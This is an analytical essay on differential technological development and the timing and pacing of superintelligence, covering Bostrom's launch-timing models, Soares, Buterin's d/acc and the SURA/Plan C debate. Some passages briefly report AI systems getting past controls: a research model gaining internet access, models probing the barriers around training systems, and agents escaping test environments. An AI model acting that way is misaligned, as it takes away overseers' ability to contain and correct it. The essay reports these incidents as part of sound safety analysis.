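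Defenders could lose to attackers even with better AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that a very capable protein-structure model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. Design is also only part of a defence. A better design tool would have saved very little time on Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. The company settled on the design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December, after large trials.

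Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work, but their condition about covering every point helps separate stronger biological defences from weaker ones. A vaccine usually covers one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose another. Good masks and clean indoor air work against almost anything that spreads through the air, including agents nobody has designed yet, which is a reason to favour them when money for biological defence is limited. They also do little to help anyone make a weapon, though an attacker could wear a mask for protection.

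### A new attack on lattice cryptography

Sometimes one project produces both offensive and defensive results. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. According to The Record's article *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one paper gives a new attack and three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The proofs are machine-checked.

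A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The encryption relies on certain problems about the grid being hard to solve, such as finding the point nearest to a given position. Many systems use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry makes encryption faster and keys smaller but might also help an attacker. These systems include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the NIST standards in Sandberg's example of a defence against quantum computers.

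The new attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the two standards. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to the new encryption. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

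Whether publishing the attack was protective depends on what attackers and defenders could do with it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that publication matters less if attackers would probably have had the information anyway, and helps defenders less if the problem is hard to fix or the fix is slow to spread. With ordinary software, these considerations usually favour publication, because attackers can find the flaws themselves and companies can send out patches automatically. Cryptography is much slower to fix. The last replacement took NIST eight years, and many organisations have yet to install it.

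However, attackers also need a large quantum computer to use this algorithm, so the threat begins only when they have both the method and the machine. Suppose the machine arrives in year 10, and attackers would have found the method themselves in year 4. Publishing the method now gives it to them four years early, but the threat still begins in year 10. If publication also brings a better standard forward from year 12 to year 8, it prevents two years of vulnerability, from year 10 to year 12.

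On these assumptions, publication is clearly protective. It would be harmful if attackers would otherwise not have found the method until after the machine was built, or if they secretly improved the attack faster than cryptographers could replace the standards. The first seems unlikely now that other developers have models capable of advanced mathematics. The second is possible, but secrecy would also have kept most cryptographers from working on a replacement. Publishing was therefore probably better for protecting future messages. It does less for messages spies have already copied, though it gives anyone with long-lived secrets a reason to add a second kind of encryption now.

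The three supportive papers are easier to classify. They help standards bodies decide which systems to trust, and an attacker gains little from them beyond learning which systems aren't worth attacking. They could do harm only if people assumed that the proofs covered other systems too.

The case for publishing a discovery is weaker when attackers could use it immediately. Britain's cyber agency says that separate, unpublished discoveries concern cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that these discoveries led American officials to urge a faster switch to new encryption, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". If a flaw affects systems people rely on today and replacing them will take years, it can be sensible to keep the details secret while warning people to switch.

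### What a usable test needs

Researchers can test a claim that a technology is protective if the claim names a threat, the people on each side and a period of time. One such claim is that AI tools that find software flaws will reduce criminal break-ins until the end of 2028 at companies that install updates within a day. Figures on break-ins could show that this is false. The same claim is probably already false for companies that take months to install updates, and a general statement that the tools "favour defence" would hide this difference.

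Whether a technology is protective depends on the threat, because it can reduce one danger and increase another. A missile shield, for example, might reduce the danger from an accidental launch but increase the danger of a deliberate first strike. It also depends on who will have the technology, who else could get it and how a rival is likely to respond. With AI, it can depend on whether defenders get access first.

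In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a tool can do harm for several years and good afterwards, so the period over which we judge it matters. Society can usually recover from a few bad years of cybercrime, so the later benefit may be worth waiting for, but it may not be if the early harm could include an engineered pandemic.

A good classification can go out of date when hacking tools become harder to detect, someone removes a model's safeguards or a mathematician improves an attack. Nielsen therefore recommends that independent people from diverse backgrounds regularly re-evaluate classifications. Independence matters because developers have a financial reason to call their own products protective. He also wonders whether prediction markets could help. They might work for questions such as how many firms attackers will break into next year, but not for whether civilisation will end, because nobody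 who correctly bet that it would could collect their winnings.

Judging a technology that helps against one threat and worsens another requires adding up its effects, which The Course Correct calls an open problem. Counting the threats on each side would be a poor method because they differ so much in size. Suppose a technology prevented 1,000 deaths a year from ordinary attacks but added a yearly chance of one in 100,000 that a catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people. It would save lives in almost every year, but the added risk would cause an expected 12,000 deaths a year.

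## Whether to speed up or slow down AI itself

People have used differential technological development to argue both for speeding up the development of superintelligence and for slowing it down. Superintelligence might protect people from other dangerous technologies, but it might also be the most dangerous technology. Bostrom's emphasis has changed more than once.

### From early superintelligence to alignment first

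In the 2002 paper that introduced the principle, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that an early arrival would help with everything that came afterwards. A superintelligence could advise governments on policy and speed up the development of defences against destructive nanotechnology, which would shorten the window of vulnerability. But developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

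Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, while nanotechnology carries a 10% risk without a superintelligence's help and 1% with it. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

The argument depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If it carried a 20% risk now but only 2% after more safety research, building it first would give a 79% chance of surviving both technologies, compared with 88% for building it second.

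By 2014 Bostrom was giving this possibility much more weight. *Superintelligence* is largely about how hard it would be to control such a system, which makes extra time to prepare valuable. Bostrom also noted in the book that people who care only about those now alive have more reason to hurry, because almost everyone alive today will otherwise be dead within a century. His 2026 paper on timing develops this point at length.

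Many people now take the principle to mean that alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, should come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a much shorter delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites his argument that slower gains in capability could give an extra year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

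A forum post, *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, separates several reasons for wanting delay. Someone may want a particular defence to arrive before AI does, AI to improve in smaller steps, or AI to arrive later so that work already under way has more time. A policy can serve one of these goals and harm another. For example, Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause in AI development. Safety researchers would gain time, but AI might advance in one large jump when the pause ended.

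### Research that more people cannot hurry

Some AI researchers defend work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helps alignment even more. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this argument in *A note about differential technological development*, because some alignment research takes a long time however many people work on it.

In his example, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them side by side, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brings it two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too few for the 25-year pieces, even if that work completes all the five-year ones.

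Soares thinks the slow part is mostly theoretical. He compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity, where one person spent years finding the right concepts. Fields also tend to build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas, finds better ones. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

Soares expects there to be little time left for alignment work once a dangerous system exists, even if far more researchers take it up then. Several developers would probably make the same discoveries at about the same time, and poor security would let those discoveries spread further.

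People who replied to Soares questioned whether his examples are typical, since mathematics and theory are unusually hard to divide among many people. Engineering is easier to divide, as rapid technical progress during wars suggests. One commenter answered that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, though large teams could do a great deal once someone had found the right framework. Another reply suggested that people may not need a complete theory. If they can align each generation of AI well enough to get its help aligning the next, practical know-how might suffice.

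Modern AI makes such help more plausible than it was when Soares wrote. A program that reasons ten times as fast as a person could in principle do 25 years of thinking in two and a half. But that speed helps only if researchers can trust the program's work on alignment, and checking unfamiliar theory is slow. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much danger that productivity removes.

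### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Safety research can bring dangerous AI closer. Christiano and others developed a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly in the hope of making AI safer. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a huge number of users and a great deal of investment.

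Newer methods have the same problem. One reply to Soares points out that techniques for supervising AI on tasks people cannot easily check often make the AI better at those tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its strongest models now continually test the barriers around its training systems. This testing is protective, but a model that is good at finding weaknesses in the barriers could also exploit them.

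A rough calculation can show when such work is worthwhile. Suppose all other safety research reduces the danger of launching a superintelligence by about 18% a year. A project that cuts the danger by a further 10% but brings the launch six months closer would leave the danger roughly unchanged, because six more months of other research would also have cut it by about 10%. If Soares is right, the project would do net harm, because extra staff could not replace the work lost in those six months. If a rival would have made the same gain in capability a month later, the project would bring the launch forward by only one month and would probably be worth doing.

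### A model of the best time to launch

Waiting makes a launch safer but exposes people to other dangers for longer. A simple model can balance the two. Let m be the background risk per year, P₀ the transition risk if people launched today, and k the rate at which safety research lowers it. After a wait of t years the transition risk is P = P₀ × e^(−kt), and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

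e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀ × e^(−kt))

To find the best date, suppose people wait for one more very short period, Δ. A background catastrophe happens in that time with probability mΔ, and it would cost them the 1 − P chance of a good launch. In return, the transition risk falls by kPΔ. The loss and the gain are equal when:

m × (1 − P) = k × P

P = m / (m + k)

Waiting improves the odds as long as the transition risk is above this level. People should launch once the risk falls to this level, or immediately if it starts below it.

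The following numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows P₀ or k. Suppose P₀ is 20% and k is 0.2, so the transition risk falls by about 18% a year. If the background risk is 2.5% a year, people should launch after about 3 years, when the transition risk reaches 11%. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, they should wait about 18 years, until the transition risk reaches 0.5%.

| Wait | Chance of success if m = 2.5% | Chance of success if m = 0.1% |
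|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 years | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| 10 years | 75.8% | 96.3% |
| 18 years | 63.4% | 97.7% |
| 30 years | 47.2% | 97.0% |

With the lower background risk, launching too late is a much smaller mistake than launching too early. Compared with waiting 18 years, waiting 30 lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, while launching immediately lowers it by almost 18 points. With the higher background risk, a ten-year wait is worse than no wait.

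The two values of m correspond to two views about whose survival matters. The 2.5% value is roughly the yearly chance of death for a person who can expect to live another 40 years. The 0.1% value is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for the current yearly risk of an existential catastrophe. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by 15 years about when to launch it.

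Rivals also change how long it is best to wait. Suppose m is 0.1%, but each year there is about a 20% chance that a rival launches first, with a system that has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe. The best wait then falls from 18 years to about 16 months. Each month of waiting still makes the careful developer's system safer, but it also gives the rival another chance to launch a more dangerous one first.

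### Two earlier models

Bostrom's paper builds on Binder (2021), which presented a very simple model that balances accumulating background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%.

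Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how long society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it in any year of use. In his main example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly extinction risk. People should stop using it once they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, up from six times at the start. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks slowly (γ = 1 in the notation of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model), they reach that point after 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one third. If the benefit shrinks faster (γ = 2), they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

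In Binder's model, waiting makes the eventual launch safer, whereas in Jones's model the danger lasts for as long as the AI runs, so people limit it by stopping the AI. How long they should run it depends heavily on how much they want to be richer. But Bostrom notes that people should tolerate much more risk in Jones's model if AI also lowers death rates, because they would be trading one danger to their lives for another.

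### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. It also leaves out unusual possibilities, such as that people are living in a computer simulation. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

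He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

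(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 97%

The threshold is so high mainly because a life expectancy of 1,400 years is much longer than one of 40. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. It is also high because Bostrom first assumes that people can't wait. If they can wait while safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, he finds that launching immediately is best only if the risk is already below about 19%.

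His table of optimal delays covers a wide range of assumptions. This is a selection from it:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
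| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are generally longest when safety research makes moderate or slow progress. People gain nothing by waiting if the research makes no progress, and they soon have most of the benefit if it progresses very fast.

Some of the results change greatly with assumptions about what people value. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the centuries of extra life count for much less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should again launch immediately. If they are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives as well, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the launch still has a 48% chance of killing everyone. When the same initial risk falls by 10% a year instead, the best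 wait stays between about 7 and 11 years across these cases. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Pausing near the end or near the beginning

The paper is more useful on when to pause. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. They could then test the real system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and use its abilities in the research. In his example, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

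At these rates, a 20% risk would fall to about 10.5% in the first 16 months, but only to about 8% over the following five years. For many starting points, the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a little over a year. If developers can also choose how soon they reach this stage, getting there sooner is often best, because research done before then is less productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

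He also models safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Instead of setting a fixed launch date, developers then choose a policy for responding to the results. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, but people are better off on average because they get the benefits sooner. Tests are useful only if whoever controls the launch will act on a bad result.

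Soares's argument directly challenges this strategy. If the important research needs decades of thought, a year with the finished system will not make up for the time people lost by hurrying towards it. The strategy also depends on someone being able to pause at the end, when the system is most valuable and competitors may be close behind. A developer that hurries and then cannot pause loses research time both before and after the system is finished.

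*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a strategy that does much of the safety research early. It uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that surpasses top experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the AI is most powerful and improving fastest. The 75% estimate is far above the 5–10% medians in surveys of AI researchers, though those surveys asked about risk more generally.

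In the model, a laboratory first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path, one year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. Even if that research is only about 70% as productive as in the model's main estimate, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. The strategy is expensive because the laboratory serves no customers until the whole period is over.

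In the model, the benefit of a pause also depends heavily on how the laboratory uses its computing power. Moving all of it into safety research gives that research 20 times its usual share but makes it only 2.7 times as fast, a milder version of Soares's point. On the model's main estimates, a one-year pause removes about 89% of all later danger if the freed computing power goes to safety research. If all computing power goes to customers instead, the pause removes about 40%, because the laboratory still learns something from watching its models in use.

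These results depend on lessons from weak models applying to much stronger ones. If most of the lessons do apply, an early pause is valuable because it protects people during every later step, but if most don't, Bostrom's late pause is better. Past experience gives limited guidance, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence with methods developed on something weaker.

### Future people, consent and distribution

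In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is shocked that Bostrom, who had done so much to draw attention to extinction, would make a case for hurrying. He objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations, and suspects that this restriction lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation that others may still follow. He particularly fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei.

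Bostrom's earlier work shows how much this restriction matters. *Astronomical Waste* calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. The 2026 paper does not refute that calculation, because it answers a different question. Even partial concern for the future changes the result. In the illustrative model, the best delay was about 3 years for people now alive, about 18 years for humanity as a whole, and about 6 years for someone who gave the two equal weight.

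In reply to critics on a forum, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the narrow view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics accepted this but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Their argument is stronger, because a government that cared even a little about the country's survival would wait longer than the times given in the main tables.

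Häggström also doubts that the paper captures what living people want. He expects most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. They may also care about their children, or about humanity continuing. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

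Consent is a separate issue because nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes getting the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When a forum commenter complained that Bostrom's analogy ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is far from ideal. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it does not show that a company or government may launch without people's consent.

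Thinking of humanity as a single patient is also misleading. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 18% a year, a person who expects to live five more years would do best with an immediate launch, while one who expects to live 60 more would prefer to wait about five years. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait.

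That argument assumes the worst off would receive the benefits. If only 10% of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years. By the same test as before, a launch would be worthwhile at any risk below 77%. But any risk would shorten the expected lives of the other 90%. A similar problem arises if x stands for the expected share of people killed, as a footnote in the paper allows. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because it would raise the average from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason not to judge a launch by average life expectancy alone.

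When several commenters asked about other ways to extend life, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait better for people now alive. In one of his scenarios with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate before launch falls to the level expected after a successful launch. Faster medical research could therefore act as a partial substitute technology for superintelligence.

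### Pauses and proposed limits in 2026

Companies have so far paused for days or weeks. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), and the headline suggests the company wanted the time for that rewrite. OpenAI also suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

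OpenAI seems to have used the second pause mainly for containment. It says that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These are sensible precautions that the company could put in place quickly.

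Eleven days is very little time for alignment research. Under the main estimates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, even a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research for that long would remove only about 8% of later danger. The model covers a more advanced stage of AI, so the figure is only a rough guide. Soares's slow theoretical work would hardly benefit from eleven days.

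Both pauses resemble what Bostrom calls a frontrunner burning its lead. He finds this type of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead, and he put the leading developers' advantage at a few months. A longer pause would require several of them to agree.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A laboratory could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The proposal closely follows the principle of differential technological development, because each increase in power has to wait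 for the matching protection. It would also reduce the pressure from rivals, which shortened the best wait from 18 years to 16 months in the illustrative model.

The laboratories would need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Suppose a model gave the four words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words.

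Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that laboratories could easily game it. Language models were already better than people at predicting text when they still failed at many tasks people find easy, so a low perplexity does not correspond to any particular level of danger.

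Kaplan also warned that the limits would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A laboratory close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more powerful without exceeding it. If reinforcement learning is also more likely to give a model goals its developers did not intend, the agreement could favour the more dangerous kind of progress.

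The AI Futures Project suggests limiting the danger directly. In its example, independent assessors would check that no company created more than a 1% existential risk in any month. Existential risk is closer to what people care about, but nobody can measure it reliably, and assessors could disagree by a factor of ten. Computing power is easier to observe, though a better algorithm can get more capability from the same chips. Laboratories may do best to combine several imperfect measures, so that a company that games one is still constrained by another.

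## Defensive acceleration and access to AI tools

Limits on AI would give people time to prepare, but someone still has to build the defences and decide who may use them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the decentralised blockchain Ethereum, does not want one company or government to make that decision. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen celebrated technology and markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, and pointed out that life expectancy rose so much in the last century that even the world wars look small beside the improvement. But he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit will not find the right direction by themselves.

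Vitalik Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralization" or "differential". It would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not concentrate power. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credits Buterin's essay with combining ideas that people often think are in tension, such as slowing down and going faster.

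Buterin sorts the technologies into four areas:

| Area | Main danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defence | Wars and disasters | Food, power and communications that keep working when supply chains fail |
| Biological defence | Natural and engineered diseases | Clean indoor air, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber defence | Break-ins, theft and spying | Encryption, zero-knowledge proofs |
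| Information defence | Deception and manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

He separates the last two because reasonable people usually agree about who the attacker is in a break-in, but often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods. An official who ruled on what is false would have a great deal of power. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, avoids this by showing a correction only when users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

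### Why defence should also spread power

Buterin prefers defences like those of democratic Switzerland, or of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states, to castles, which also give their lords power over everyone inside. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he contrasted mountains, where small groups can hold out, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He thinks places like the steppe produce the governments that most people would call dystopian, and that technology can make the world more like the mountains. The pattern has obvious exceptions, such as North Korea, which is mostly mountainous, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

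Buterin departs furthest from Bostrom on decentralisation. Bostrom would accept intensive surveillance and a strong global authority if destruction stayed easier than defence. Under his principle, a surveillance network can count as protective because it lowers other risks. But it fails Buterin's second condition because whoever runs it gains power over everyone else. An air filter meets both conditions because it protects everyone in the room and gives its owner no power over them.

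Buterin also ran polls on what to do with a technology too dangerous for anyone to use freely. On three platforms, and for three possible monopolists, large majorities preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly. His respondents probably distrust central authority more than most people do, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thinks. But Buterin considers even a decade's delay extremely harmful, so the polls do show that his readers would give up a lot to avoid a monopoly.

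The programme is weakest against a cheap weapon that no available defence can stop. Buterin replied in the interview that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it is not clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Strong defences can compensate in this way only when an attacker needs to win in several areas at once, and secure software, for example, will not protect anyone from an airborne virus.

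### Liability and a pause in hardware

By January 2025, Buterin had added measures for dangers that defence might not handle. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) also briefly lists progress since the first essay, including government identity systems that use zero-knowledge proofs. These examples show activity, but they do not yet show that harm has fallen.

According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), Buterin's essay focuses on AI safety regulation, the role of cryptocurrency in d/acc, and funding for public goods. The first of his two proposed measures for AI is legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI systems. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm that it could afford to pay for. It is much less of a deterrent against a catastrophe, because no company could compensate the victims and the courts might not survive to order compensation.

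The second is a global "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%. In Buterin's design, every industrial AI chip would need fresh permission each week from three international bodies. The same permission would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. During a two-year pause that left 10% of computing power, developers could do about ten weeks' worth of ordinary computing and keep improving their algorithms.

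The soft pause brings Buterin closer to Bostrom, since it needs a worldwide authority and inspectors who can find chips without the lock. They still differ because Buterin's authority could only stop everyone or no one, which makes it less useful to a tyrant than a surveillance system, but also less useful against a single reckless laboratory.

### The dispute over Plan C

In November 2026 Buterin argued publicly with Scott Alexander, who had published *Against SURA*, an essay about a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to this position, companies worried about AI should stop developing it even if their rivals continue, their employees should resign, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI without waiting for others.

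Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reconstructs Alexander's argument. Alexander thinks a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from Plan C, the fallback if the race continues. In his view, Plan C needs safety-minded people in the leading companies, and SURA would remove them.

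In Buterin's summary of Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously first race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason for wanting a lead. Monitoring and delays cost money, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says the sponsorship did not affect his views.

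Whether this reasoning holds depends partly on how much competition makes companies hurry. Suppose a careful company would launch superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a reckless rival with a 50% risk, and each has an even chance of getting there first. The overall risk is 35%. If the careful company quits and the rival is then certain to launch, the risk rises to 50%, so the careful company should stay. But its presence may make both companies hurry. If that raises their risks to 40% and 65%, the overall risk is 52.5%, and the world would be slightly safer if the careful company had quit.

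Much of the disagreement depends on which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and nobody knows. Mowshowitz counts the time lost to racing among the main arguments for SURA, but agrees with Alexander that a fallback matters because the global pause may fail. He expects moderate versions of SURA would probably help even the fallback, though he calls the direction of the effect unclear.

### Buterin's objection and the replies to it

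Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes Plan C using a distinction Alexander drew years earlier. Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which is symmetric because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin argues that Plan C is symmetric too, since a company with bad values could follow the same four steps and be just as sure that it was the good one. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from looking for rules that opponents could also accept to choosing a small group to trust. He has "medium confidence in all of this".

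He also doubts that the plan would work. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists the premises he considers uncertain: that anyone can align such a system, that a laboratory can separate its capabilities from its safety properties, and that the front-runner can stay in control during a race. If several laboratories adopted Plan C, each might see the others' speed as a threat, and all would race while claiming to protect the public. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports a further worry that plans for sharing the wealth afterwards would mainly benefit the company's own country. People elsewhere would have no claim they could enforce.

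Alexander replied that he favours bargains that benefit everyone, and that his first two choices are a mutual pause by governments and a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He denies that the better side should surrender if a bargain fails. For example, he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

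This is a good answer to the point about symmetric weapons. Artillery works equally well for invaders and defenders, and few people conclude that defenders should stop using it. It is a weaker answer to the danger of the technology itself. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, imagines a country that races to build enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, so that it can seize power before a worse country does. If a careful company makes a mistake, its superintelligence might kill everyone, a risk that Ukraine's shells do not pose.

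In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked an extreme version of a unilateral pause. A company could halt its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. In the first set of numbers above, if such a pause cut the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, the overall risk would rise from 35% to 36.5%. If a mutual pause would lower the risk to 10%, the attempt would be worthwhile as long as the rivals had at least about a 6% chance of joining. Irving adds that a conditional promise can be harder for a company than a simple pause, because keeping the promise requires acting on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing.

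### Trust in one holder against wide access

Alexander's weakest premise is that a company can be relied on to give up its lead when that lead is worth most. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and neither required it to give up a decisive advantage, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do with such an advantage at stake. A company that meant to keep its word might still lose control of its AI system. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments. Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies may fail to agree on a pause.

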